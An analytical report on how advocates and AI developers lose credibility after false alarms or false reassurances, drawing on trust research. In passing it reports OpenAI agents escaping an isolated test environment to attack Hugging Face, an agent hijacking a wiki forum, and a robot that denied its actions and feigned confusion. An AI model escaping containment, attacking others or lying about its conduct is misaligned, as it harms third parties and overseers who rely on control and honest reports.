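# False AI alarms, false reassurances and who loses credibility

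## The two errors and the credibility at stake

Public argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) depends largely on whom people believe, because few people can test an AI system themselves. Some speakers warn too strongly, as when CBS News' 2026 headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* presented a share of surveyed victims as a share of all attacks. Others reassure too much. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described new controls to isolate its riskier experiments from the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that on 20 September one of the company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had got online anyway.

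Advocates and developers make much of the public comment on AI danger. Advocates are people and groups outside the AI companies who campaign for caution, and developers are the companies that build and sell advanced AI systems. An alarm is a public statement that a danger is present or near. A reassurance is a public statement that something is safe or under control, and it is false if events then contradict it. Developers raise alarms as well as offering reassurances. In the same August document, OpenAI warned that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

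### Four outcomes

Psychologists classify these errors using signal detection theory, which grew out of experiments on the senses. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a dark room and repeatedly says whether a faint light has come on. The experimenter knows whether it has, and can tell when the person misses a light or reports one that wasn't there. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, applied the theory to people who judge and report risks, such as doctors or the managers of nuclear plants, and kept its names for the outcomes.

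| | Speaker reports danger | Speaker reports safety, or overlooks danger |
|---|---|---|
| Danger is real | Hit: in August 2026 OpenAI warned that Astra might reach a critical level of hacking ability, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had. | Miss: OpenAI ran AI agents in a test environment it called "highly isolated"; in July 2026 they broke out and attacked another company, Hugging Face. |
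| Danger is absent | False alarm (disputed case): warnings that human-level AI was imminent, which White House advisers declared wrong after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. | All-clear (open case): OpenAI's judgement in September 2026 that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. |

The hit is fairly clear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and chained them into working attacks. However, OpenAI assessed its own model and also wrote the threshold that Astra crossed.

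The miss is also clear-cut. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported OpenAI's phrase "highly isolated", and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), there were warning signs beforehand.

False alarms about AI are hard to find. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, declaring that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do whatever humans can) "effectively proven wrong". Their evidence was one disappointing product. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI, replied that the case for caution "isn't about imminence". A year later, OpenAI was trying to claim that it had already reached AGI, which GZERO Media's *AI will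 kill us all. Or it won’t* reports somewhat scornfully. GZERO Media rejects the claim, but the prediction has hardly failed if people are still arguing over whether AGI has arrived.

A reassurance about a product covers every day that people use it, so a single failure can prove it wrong at any time. OpenAI's claim about Astra's safeguards therefore can't be confirmed as long as anyone runs the model.

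### Overclaims, honest mistakes and lies

The table leaves out how far a statement goes beyond its evidence, though much of the dispute over AI warnings is about this. A warning is a false alarm if the danger was not there, whereas any statement that goes beyond its evidence is an overclaim, whether or not the danger is real.

The ransomware figure is an overclaim. Semperis, the security firm that ran the survey, reported that criminals had used AI in attacks on 84% of the victims it polled. But 69% of the victims had suffered more than one successful attack in the previous year, and a company that criminals hit five times, using AI once, would presumably count in full towards the 84%. The share of attacks that used AI could therefore be much lower. One can object to the headline and still accept the survey's numbers and that criminals use AI.

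Accounts of the Hugging Face attack have drawn the same charge. In *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), the conservative site Townhall summarises an article from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and blames engineers who had switched off safeguards, recognised that the model was exploiting a weakness and let it continue. Transformer calls the attack a textbook case of loss of control, though it grants that OpenAI had disabled the guardrails on purpose. None of these publications denies that the agents broke into another company's systems. If Townhall is right, those who spoke of rogue machines overclaimed, but the danger they pointed to was still real.

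The boy in the fable lied about the wolf. A post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet points out that people now use "crying wolf" for anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine, with little suggestion of deceit. This usage is unfair to people who warned honestly, but audiences may actually react to them as they would to liars. Whether they do is an empirical question.

Reassurances divide in the same way, into honest mistakes and knowing falsehoods. OpenAI's August statement looks like an honest mistake, since Kahn reports nothing to suggest that the company knew of the gap in its controls, and OpenAI published an account of the failure within a week. To call a reassurance knowingly false, a critic needs proof of what the speaker knew at the time, which outsiders seldom have. Silence is harder to classify. TechRadar accused OpenAI of hiding for weeks that an agent had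 hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI answered that neither it nor the wider AI community yet had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. An audience could fairly treat that silence as concealment, even with no false statement to point to.

### Claims that nobody can score yet

Most of the prominent AI warnings don't yet fit any of the four boxes. Some name no date, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* collects several of these. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, gave a chance of "between 10% and 50%" that AI would destroy humanity. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke of a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. There is no settled definition of human-level AI, so the passing of a particular date wouldn't discredit Christiano.

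Others name a date and a low probability. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the developer Anthropic, estimates a greater than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within the next decade. Suppose his figure is exactly 10% and a sceptic says 1%. Hubinger then gives a 90% chance that this won't happen, and the sceptic gives 99%. If it doesn't happen, that outcome was only 1.1 times as probable on the sceptic's view as on Hubinger's, so a listener who began evenly split between them should end up only about 52 to 48 in the sceptic's favour. If it does happen, no one will be left to judge who was right.

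The worldspiritsockpuppet post applies arithmetic to the fable. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as a wasted alarm, then up to 99 false alarms are worth sounding to stop one real attack. A shepherd who follows that rule is right to keep sounding the alarm even though nearly all his alarms are false. The post proposes that critics collect many predictions from the same person or movement and score them together, because a long record can expose a careless forecaster and a single non-event cannot.

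Some critics object to the probabilities themselves. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* dismisses the 10% figures as guesswork made to look mathematical, and Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* treats them as a way of laundering speculation. They have a point that no one measured these probabilities. Scoring forecasters' records is also a limited remedy, because someone could forecast next year's AI products very well and still have no special insight into extinction. But a warning isn't a false alarm just because its probability is unmeasured, and Big Technology itself takes the Hugging Face attack as a glimpse of what people warning about AI fear.

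Vague reassurances are also somewhat hard to disprove. OpenAI's statement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" gives no number or time period. But an assurance about a particular system can fail publicly on a particular day, as one did in September. An undated alarm cannot fail that way, though audiences can stop believing it without waiting for a formal refutation, as the White House reaction to GPT-5 showed.

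### Whose belief, and belief in what

A loss of credibility is a fall, after an error, in how far a given audience believes the speaker's next statement, which is different from being proved wrong. The loss varies by audience, because the public, officials, journalists, customers and researchers see different errors and care about different things. Officials such as Sacks and Krishnan treated GPT-5 as settling the argument. The 20 people interviewed for Obsolete, all of whom study or advocate AI safety and governance, mostly moved their forecasts slightly later and kept their view of the danger. A customer deciding whether to give a developer's product access to company files has good reason to remember a failed reassurance and may never have read an advocate's alarm.

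Commentators often guess at these losses. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complains that after so many inflated claims from AI insiders, citizens "no longer know what to believe". He may be right, but he offers no measurement. Prospect carried nearly the opposite complaint, that journalists took the September 2026 warnings on trust because the people giving them built the technology. Both complaints could be true of different audiences.

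*The Determinants of Trust and Credibility in Environmental Risk Communication* (Peters, Covello and McCallum, 1997) identifies three perceptions on which trust depends: knowledge and expertise, concern and care, and openness and honesty. An audience deciding whether to believe someone about a risk judges whether the speaker is competent, cares what happens to the public, and is telling the truth.

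Eiser and White tie each of these judgements to a feature of the detection task. Competence corresponds to discrimination, the ability to tell a real light from an imagined one. Care corresponds to response bias, the tendency to lean towards "danger" or "safe" when the evidence is unclear. They argue that a company that profits from a product will look biased towards approving it. Honesty corresponds to what they call communication bias, the speaker's readiness to be open about a decision and its outcome.

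Under this scheme, an honest false alarm hurts the warner's reputation for competence but may leave their reputation for care intact or even strengthen it. An overclaim is riskier for an advocate, because listeners who conclude that the exaggeration was deliberate will also doubt the advocate's honesty. A developer whose reassurance proves wrong looks incompetent and may also look indifferent to the people it put at risk. If it knew better or kept quiet, it loses its reputation for honesty too.

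### High and low starting points

How much trust a speaker loses after an error depends on how much they had before it. Eiser and White distinguish baseline trust, the general level of trust in a speaker, from marginal trust, the change that follows a single event. On the 0-to-6 scale they used in their surveys, a speaker who starts at 1 can lose at most one point.

Another, less mechanical reason is that an error does less damage to a speaker whom the audience more readily expected to be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reliable speaker's statements fail 10% of the time and an unreliable speaker's fail 50% of the time. An audience thinks an advocate is 80% likely to be reliable and a developer only 20% likely. If each makes one error, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, lowers the advocate to 44% and the developer to 5%, a loss of 36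 points for the advocate and 15 for the developer. The loss is smaller again when trust is very high. A speaker at 99% drops only to 95%, because an audience that confident attributes the error to bad luck.

The advocate at 44% is still far more credible than the developer at 5%, so the speaker who loses more credibility can still be the one people believe. The example also assumes that audiences trust advocates more than developers to begin with, and that they judge false alarms and false reassurances in the same way.

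Many people who worry about AI warnings take the second assumption for granted. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI hype, fears that exaggeration now will lead the public to ignore warnings when true AGI arrives. His fear implies that being wrong hurts an advocate, who has little to offer except judgement, more than it hurts a company with products to sell. Eiser and White's theory suggests the opposite, because it holds that a person who errs towards caution has at least shown concern for the public.

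The hypothesis tested is that an advocate who overstates a risk loses more credibility than a developer who gives a comparably serious false reassurance. The rival hypothesis is that the developer loses more, because audiences forgive false alarms more readily than false reassurances.

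## Why bad news usually lowers trust more than good news raises it

Most studies of how a single piece of news affects trust concern the nuclear and food industries. In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic coined the term trust asymmetry for the finding that negative events lower trust more than comparable positive events raise it. If this held for everyone, an advocate or developer who made any error would lose a lot of trust and regain it only slowly through a good record. Later researchers confirmed the finding in several settings but also found audiences for whom it disappears or reverses.

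### Forty-five events at a nuclear plant

Slovic and his colleagues gave people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant. People rated how much each one would raise or lower their trust in the managers, on a scale from -7 to +7. Many statements had an opposite. For example, one described good records of operations and fuel shipments, and another described poor ones.

Slovic originally reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White later averaged all the answers in his data, which came from about a hundred people. Negative statements lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and positive ones raised it by 3.07, so bad news typically weighed about one and a half times as much as good news. That gap is sizeable, but much smaller than you would expect if one mistake destroyed trust for good, as is popularly believed.

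Individual items also varied widely around the averages. Falsified records and employees drunk on the job lowered trust most, followed closely by cover-ups and lies to the government. People cared much less if managers lived far from the plant or gave nothing to local charities. A serious accident that the staff had brought under control was also among the least damaging items, so these respondents seem to have lost trust over dishonesty and negligence more than over accidents themselves. The good news that raised trust most was that a local board had the authority to close the plant.

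### Why bad news might weigh more

Slovic thought that visibility partly explained the difference. Bad news tends to come as a specific incident, such as an accident or the discovery of a lie, while good news is often the absence of one. He asked how many positive events a single day of safe operation represents. He also argued that people give negative information more weight and believe it more readily.

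Giving bad news more weight can be rational. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful plant has an incident in 1% of months and a careless plant in 10%. An incident is then ten times as likely at the careless plant, but a quiet month is only 1.1 times as likely at the careful one. By Bayes' rule, it would take about 24 quiet months to cancel out one incident. The same reasoning applies to commentators. Careful and careless ones both get most things right, so one gross exaggeration is stronger evidence of carelessness than a dozen accurate remarks are of care.

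*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives a similar account of people who receive recommendations from a machine. Users who trust the machine have learned to expect answers close to the truth, so a single answer that is far off gives them reason to doubt that expectation. Distrustful users expect the answers to vary widely and sometimes be right, so an accurate one doesn't change their minds.

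What people say about their trust can also differ from what they do. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes an experiment in which participants worked with an AI system that began to misclassify things and then stopped making those errors. Afterwards, their joint performance with the system and their reported reliance on it returned to earlier levels, but their reported trust did not recover. A developer could therefore keep its customers after a failure and still have lost credibility with them, so sales are a poor measure of the damage.

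Bad reports about a person also seem to need less support than good ones to affect trust. *The Impact of Third-Party Information on Trust* describes an experiment in which participants heard something about a partner before deciding whether to trust them. The effect of a good report depended on who gave it and how reliable it was. Even a slight hint of untrustworthiness lowered trust, whether it came from a friend or a stranger and whether it was based on experience or gossip. If this carries over to public argument, an accusation of exaggeration or concealment could lower trust in the accused even when it comes from a poor source.

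### Single events and general policies

Some of Slovic's 45 statements described a single event, such as an accident at a plant in another state, and others described a general policy, such as careful selection and training of employees. In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) separated the two kinds in Slovic's data, then wrote new statements for a second study. The table gives the average size of the change in trust in nuclear managers, whether trust rose or fell.

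| Type of information | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Single events, Slovic's statements (7-point maximum) | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| General policies, Slovic's statements (7-point maximum) | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| Single events, new statements (3-point maximum) | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| General policies, new statements (3-point maximum) | 1.69 | 1.68 |

Bad events had about twice the effect on trust of good events in both studies. For policies, the gap was small in Slovic's data and absent with the new statements. Eiser and White conclude that managers who want to build trust should describe policies that constrain their behaviour over time instead of advertising individual good deeds.

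AI developers already do something like this. OpenAI's August 2026 document on isolating risky experiments described a policy, while the escape the following month was an event. But the participants in these studies took each statement as a fact about the plant, whereas people who hear a company announce its own good policies must decide whether to believe it. The gains in the table are therefore probably larger than a developer could expect from a press release.

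Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience*, raise another problem with the comparison. Policies concern intentions and procedures, while events are outcomes, so they differ in more than specificity. They instead compared outcomes people experienced with probabilities people read about, in a game played for small sums. A player could take a safe 10 yuan or let a partner split a larger sum, in which case the partner might return 15 yuan or only 8. After a fair split, players' willingness to rely on the partner rose by 0.40 on a 9-point scale, and after an unfair one it fell by 1.32. When other players read that partners were fair 80% or 20% of the time, good and bad information had similar effects on their choices.

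The first result was barely statistically significant, and all the players were Chinese students. But if it is right, a customer whose files an AI system deleted should react more strongly than someone who reads a statistic about how often such systems fail.

### What the audience already thinks

Nuclear power was an unusual case for drawing general conclusions about trust, because many people already disliked it. White and Eiser tested whether this mattered by writing twelve news items, half good and half bad, and telling participants that the items were about either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news again had the larger effect for nuclear power, but good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals.

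Eiser and White later described this as a general reversal, but the published summary claims only that positive policies outweighed negative ones in pharmaceuticals. In both versions, the asymmetry shrank when the industry changed. But the two industries differ in both how much people like them and how dangerous people think they are, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

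Other studies suggest that people's prior opinions matter. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports surveys about nuclear power and the food supply. People who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did, whether the news was bad or good. In the nuclear survey, distrustful people found bad news more informative than good news, and they rated the good news as less positive than trusting people did.

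The clearest real-world case comes from a survey on nuclear power that Eiser and two colleagues posted shortly before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. When they questioned the same people again afterwards, opposition had grown, both to new plants and to an existing plant about 16 kilometres away. However, the shift was modest, even after the worst accident in the industry's history, and people's attitudes were still highly predictable from their earlier ones. Some may have reasoned that an accident at a Soviet reactor was weak evidence about British ones, but people use that kind of reasoning to protect opinions they already hold.

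Prior opinion doesn't fully explain the asymmetry. *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which most of the British public opposed. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall. People with clear views, for or against, interpreted events in line with those views, but bad news still affected people in the middle more than good news did. The asymmetry therefore seems to hold among undecided people, whom both sides of a public dispute usually hope to persuade.

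High or low trust can also reinforce itself. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, ran an experimental survey of 393 student nurses about how managers communicated risks at work. Openness raised trust less than a lack of communication lowered it, as Slovic would have predicted. Further bad news about risk reduced trust among nurses who already had little, and further good news raised trust only among those who already had a lot.

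The nurses' reaction to bad news conflicts with the machine-trust account and with the earlier Bayesian example, in which the more trusted speaker lost more trust. This is likely because some errors are easier to explain away than others. Someone who sees a machine's answer next to the correct one can't easily dispute the mistake, but someone who hears a bad report about a trusted manager can decide that the report is unreliable or that the incident was an exception.

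*Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) reports that people's attitudes to the technology appeared to determine how much they trusted sources of information, while trust in a source did little to change how they reacted to the information. If that is right, a person may distrust a speaker mainly because the speaker disagrees with them, and may use the speaker's past errors as justification. However, Siegrist (2021) warns in *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of this literature, that most of the studies are surveys, which provide limited evidence about causes.

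Public trust can also recover faster than the asymmetry suggests. James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, used European opinion surveys to track British confidence in the companies, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology. Confidence fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, amid alarming news about food and genetically modified crops, then rose to 50% by 2002.

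James and Marks suggest that knowledge of science moderated the effect of the bad news. Simpler explanations are possible. Press coverage became less negative after 1999, and none of the feared harm to health or the environment from biotechnology had appeared. Three surveys aren't enough to separate these explanations, but the figures do show that trust can recover after a run of bad news, at least when the harm doesn't materialise.

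### Warnings and reassurances

The evidence discussed so far concerns news about the people in charge of a hazard. Researchers have also tested whether people believe a message more readily when it reports danger than when it reports safety. Advocates mostly report danger, while developers report both.

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001), in *Better Negative than Positive*, ran three studies of how people react to scientific findings about possible health hazards, including a food colouring. People trusted research that indicated a risk more than research that indicated little risk, regardless of the source's credibility. Their confidence also rose with the size of the indicated risk. Taken at face value, this favours whoever makes the most alarming claim.

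But findings of harm are also usually definite results, whereas findings of safety are usually failures to find anything, and people may simply prefer definite results. White, Pahl and colleagues (2003), in *Trust in Risky Messages*, separated the effect of harm from the effect of definiteness in an experiment with 235 people. Warnings still won more trust, though only people who already had a negative attitude to the additives distrusted the reassuring messages. In a second experiment, 252 people read about a vitamin, which most people regard favourably. They had more confidence in whichever message fitted their existing attitude, and the reassuring messages changed their view of the risk more than the warnings did.

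People also believe warnings more readily on subjects other than food additives, so prejudice against additives is not the only explanation. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, wrote ten facts on varied subjects in two ways, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit. In effect, the share of people who suffer some harm became the share who escape it. When 202 American internet users rated how likely the statements were to be true on a 7-point scale, the hazard versions averaged 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. The gap was widest among people who saw the world as a dangerous place, so prior outlook mattered here too.

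Fessler and colleagues explain this by noting that ignoring a true warning can be fatal, while heeding a false one usually wastes some effort, so it is safer to believe warnings a little too easily. Smoke detectors are made sensitive for the same reason, even though burnt toast sometimes sets them off.

A warning may also improve people's opinion of the person who gives it. *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015) reports five studies in which people compared two sources of information, only one of which mentioned a potential danger. In one pair of texts about a trek in the Amazon, one writer mentioned leeches that could cause serious burns, and the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. When asked who was more competent, 73% chose the writer who mentioned the leeches and 22% chose the other. The preference remained when the second text contained something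 negative but harmless, such as the poverty of the region, but it disappeared for products where the two texts seemed to convey about the same danger.

These participants never learned whether the leeches were real, so Boyer and Parren measured only the credit a warning earns when people first hear it. An advocate whose alarm turns out to be false might lose that credit or more. People thought the warner was more competent but didn't think better of them in general, so a warning alone probably won't persuade a suspicious audience that an advocate is honest.

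### Whose errors count in the argument over AI

Trust asymmetry doesn't show that advocates lose more trust for their errors than developers do, because it compares the effects of good and bad news about the same speaker. An advocate and a developer could both lose more trust from a failure than they gain from a success, and we couldn't tell from the size of that gap which of them loses more. Finding out whether people judge false alarms as harshly as missed dangers would also take experiments that compare the two directly.

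The research also applies better to developers than to advocates. Slovic's respondents rated managers who ran a hazardous plant, and the nurses rated managers responsible for their safety. Such managers are reasonable stand-ins for a company whose AI system fails. Slovic didn't ask his respondents about a campaigner who had exaggerated the plant's danger. The Bayesian argument also applies to campaigners, because an exaggeration can reveal carelessness just as an incident can, but the measurements don't cover them.

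Developers are probably at a disadvantage because their failures are easier to see than false alarms. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there was a date, a victim and eventually an official report. Readers had to check the ransomware headline against the survey to see that it overclaimed, and most wouldn't. An advocate who names a year for a catastrophe loses this advantage, because everyone can see when the year has passed.

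People's prior view of AI should also affect how they interpret the errors they notice. An enthusiast can treat a developer's failed reassurance as a normal early problem and a safety advocate's exaggerated claim as typical of the whole movement. Someone already worried about AI can treat the failed reassurance as typical of the industry and the exaggerated claim as an isolated mistake. White House advisers and AI safety specialists reacted differently to GPT-5, which fits this pattern. But the two groups also knew different things and had different reasons for their views, so their reactions could have differed for other reasons.

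Some direct evidence links attitudes to AI with trust in AI products. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT* (2025), a study of university students, reports that those who thought AI's effect on society was mainly positive had an average trust score of 3.55 for ChatGPT, against 3.02 for those who saw both good and bad effects. The study can't show which came first, because students who like ChatGPT may think better of AI as a result. It also measured trust in a chatbot, which is different from believing its maker's assurances about safety.

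Of these students, 53% saw AI's effects as both positive and negative. If people like them resemble the undecided respondents in the British survey on genetically modified food, bad news about either advocates or developers will affect them more than good news. Committed supporters and opponents of AI will mostly find reasons to keep their opinions.

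## Why false alarms and missed dangers are judged differently

Eiser and White suspected that patients would more easily forgive a doctor who mistakes a harmless growth for cancer than one who tells a cancer patient that nothing is wrong. Studies that sorted news into good and bad could not reveal such a difference. They built a model of how people judge those who manage risks, then tested it by describing managers who had made each kind of correct and mistaken decision.

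### Accuracy, caution and openness

In the model, people judge a risk manager's accuracy, caution when the evidence is unclear, and openness. Accuracy and caution are easy to confuse. Suppose two inspectors each check 100 pipes, 10 of which have cracks. The cautious inspector flags 9 of the cracked pipes and 18 of the sound ones. The relaxed inspector flags 6 cracked pipes and 3 sound ones. By the measure used in signal detection theory, they are about equally good at telling cracked pipes from sound ones, because the relaxed inspector could match the other's results by flagging pipes on weaker evidence. Someone counting errors would hire the relaxed inspector, who makes 7 to the cautious one's 19. But someone living next to the pipeline would probably prefer the cautious inspector, who misses one cracked pipe rather than four.

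Eiser and White expected most people to think like the neighbour about many risks, but not all. Courts that presume innocence would rather free some guilty people than convict innocent ones, so they prefer misses to false alarms. Eiser and White say that whether the public would trust a magistrate more after one error or the other probably depends on how serious the crime was.

They predicted that correct decisions would do more for trust than wrong ones, that leaning towards judging something dangerous would do more than leaning towards judging it safe, and that open managers would be trusted more than secretive ones.

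### The nuclear plant experiment

Participants read about eight events at a nuclear power station and said how much each would change their trust in its management. The events covered hits, misses, false alarms and all-clears, each in an open and a concealed version. In the open false alarm, managers shut the plant and warned residents of an incident, but the warning system turned out to be faulty. In the concealed one, they evacuated employees over a suspected fire and told residents nothing because it was a false alarm. In the open miss, they admitted in a press statement that they had wrongly ignored corrosion in a storage tank, which had led to a toxic release.

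Eiser and White reported averages for three ways of dividing the events and plotted the changes in trust on a scale from -3 to +3. Their statistics imply 64 participants.

| Comparison | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards danger (hits, false alarms) against leaning towards safety (all-clears, misses) | +0.37 | -0.95 (printed as -1.96) | 1.32 |
| Open against concealed | +0.22 | -0.80 | 1.02 |
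| Correct against wrong | -0.19 | -0.39 | 0.20 |

The -1.96 in their working paper is almost certainly a misprint. All three comparisons divide the same eight events, so each should have the same overall average. The second and third both average -0.29, and the first does only if the figure for all-clears and misses is about -0.95.

The third gap was too small to be statistically significant, so being right made little measurable difference. Trust rose more after the open false alarm than after the open hit. It fell after three of the four concealed events, but not after the concealed false alarm. Only the concealed miss caused a very large loss of trust, and the loss was much smaller when managers admitted the tank was corroded.

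In their 2006 journal article *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, White and Eiser reported the same pattern in two experiments of this kind and named it the False Alarm Effect. Eiser and White also describe consistent results for travel vaccinations, computer viruses and the licensing of new drugs.

Based on the averages in the table, participants trusted managers who wrongly saw danger (false alarms) about 1.1 points more than managers who correctly saw none (all-clears). Hits appear in both the "danger" group and the "correct" group, so subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels them out and leaves false alarms against all-clears. Participants may have thought that a manager who dismissed a warning sign and turned out to be right was merely lucky. For a developer, this suggests that even a correct reassurance may earn little trust.

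"Open" also meant different things in different events. After the miss, managers admitted a mistake, but in the false alarm they only told residents about an incident, and the description mentions no apology for being wrong. The experiment therefore shows that people forgive a public warning that proves unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that an advocate would gain by retracting a mistaken claim, although the results for misses point that way.

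### Testing the model again

Eight descriptions are a small base for a general theory, since one badly chosen example could distort the result for its whole category. *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers* (White and Johnson, 2010) therefore pooled three experiments and four surveys by two research teams. All three judgements mattered for trust, largely regardless of the hazard or the method. Together they explained, on average, 43% of the variance between people in how much they trusted a manager.

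That figure probably makes the model look slightly better than it is, because survey respondents who already trust a manager for other reasons are likely to rate that manager as competent, careful and honest too. The experiments are less open to this objection because the researchers decided what the manager did.

White and Johnson also looked for interactions, in which one judgement changes the effect of another. Earlier studies had led them to expect some, but those they found were weak and contradictory. This might seem to undermine the False Alarm Effect, because it concerns a particular combination of caution, openness and error.

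Most of the effect appears without any interaction between the factors. In the nuclear experiment, adding the separate effects of leaning towards danger, being open and being wrong to the overall average of -0.29 predicts that an open false alarm raises trust by about 0.78 and a concealed miss lowers it by about 1.56. A general liking for caution and for openness is therefore enough for an open false alarm to raise trust. But the same sum predicts a gain of 0.98 for an open hit, so an interaction is needed to explain why a false alarm beat a hit. We can more safely conclude that people can reward an open false alarm than that they prefer it to a correct warning.

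People who work with automated systems show a similar preference, but false alarms do not raise their trust. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* summarises research in which both errors reduce trust, though false alarms typically reduce it less than misses. In a pharmacy, a system that wrongly questions a pill takes a moment of the pharmacist's time, whereas one that overlooks the wrong pill can lead to a dispensing error. A machine's false alarm does not show concern for the patient, which might explain why it does not increase trust.

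### Confidence in a wrong claim

People commonly take confidence as a sign of accuracy. Arkes and Kajdasz (2011), in *Intuitive Theories of Behavior*, cite a 1972 US Supreme Court ruling that allowed jurors to consider a witness's confidence when assessing accuracy. So a speaker who wants people to believe a warning or a reassurance has a reason to sound certain.

In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses who had got something wrong. Witnesses who had been confident about the error lost more credibility than witnesses who had been unsure, and the less confident witness could end up seeming more credible. They concluded that people judge a speaker's calibration, which is how well the speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. For example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster is right nine times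 out of ten when claiming to be 90% sure.

This is sensible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose listeners think a speaker is 80% likely to be calibrated and 20% likely to be a bluffer, who is right half the time however certain they sound. The speaker claims to be 95% sure and is wrong. A calibrated speaker would be wrong about such a claim 5% of the time and a bluffer 50% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the speaker is calibrated falls from 80% to 29%. If the speaker had claimed to be only 60% sure, that probability would have fallen to 76%.

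The reward for being right is much smaller. A correct claim made with 95% confidence would lift the speaker from 80% to 88%, and one made with 60% confidence would lift them to 83%.

This should protect careful advocates, such as those who gave catastrophe a 10% chance, if listeners remember the 10%, but they may not. When David Sacks declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong, he didn't distinguish people who had been sure that human-level AI was imminent from people who had thought it possible. Developers also choose how much certainty to express. OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated" and would probably have lost less credibility when its agents broke out if it had published an estimate of the chance of escape.

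The penalty also depends on someone checking. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that confident but inaccurate advisers had low credibility once people saw their record. When the record was unavailable or costly to obtain, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate, and people were less interested in paying to check them. Nobody can yet check a claim about what AI will do in twenty years, so an advocate or developer who overstates one may benefit from sounding confident for a long time. Overstating a claim about next month's product is a more immediate risk because people can soon check it.

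*False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings for disaster agencies, recommends including information about uncertainty in every warning and explaining to the public why false alarms and near misses happened. It defines a near miss as an event that came without a warning and could have caused harm but didn't. AI developers rarely have an obvious reason to publicise near misses, because the public may never learn of them otherwise.

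### Apology and denial

A speaker who is open about an error must still decide whether to accept blame. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of how people responded to a job candidate accused of an accounting violation in an earlier job. Some participants heard that the candidate had lacked the necessary knowledge, and others that the candidate had acted dishonestly. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was about competence, but a denial worked better when it was about integrity.

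One likely reason is that people accept that competent people sometimes make mistakes, but treat a single dishonest act as evidence of bad character. An apology expresses regret and a wish to improve, but an apology for dishonesty also confirms the accusation, which may do more harm than the regret does good.

Denial is risky, however. Kim and colleagues also found that people who had denied the accusation fared better than those who had apologised if evidence of innocence emerged later, but worse if evidence of guilt emerged.

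Research on AI systems that respond to their own mistakes fits that second finding. *AI Apology*, a 2024 review, reports that denial repaired trust less well than most alternatives, such as apologies, explanations and promises. In one experiment, a robot teammate made decisions that went against the team's goal, then denied it and feigned confusion. The denial was hardly plausible, and some of the researchers suggest that such study designs left participants little room for doubt. Systems that blamed themselves as part of a sincere apology recovered trust better than systems that avoided responsibility, especially after severe failures.

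An advocate who honestly misjudged a danger should apologise. An advocate accused of deliberate exaggeration may do better to deny it, since outsiders can rarely prove what someone privately believed. A developer accused of hiding an incident takes a greater risk by denying it, because companies keep logs and emails that investigators may obtain.

Many accusations involve both competence and integrity. In its reply to TechRadar about the hijacked wiki forum, OpenAI said that no clear reporting standard existed, presenting its silence as a gap in procedure and therefore a competence problem. Readers who think the company stayed silent to protect itself will see an integrity problem, and the lack of a standard won't satisfy them.

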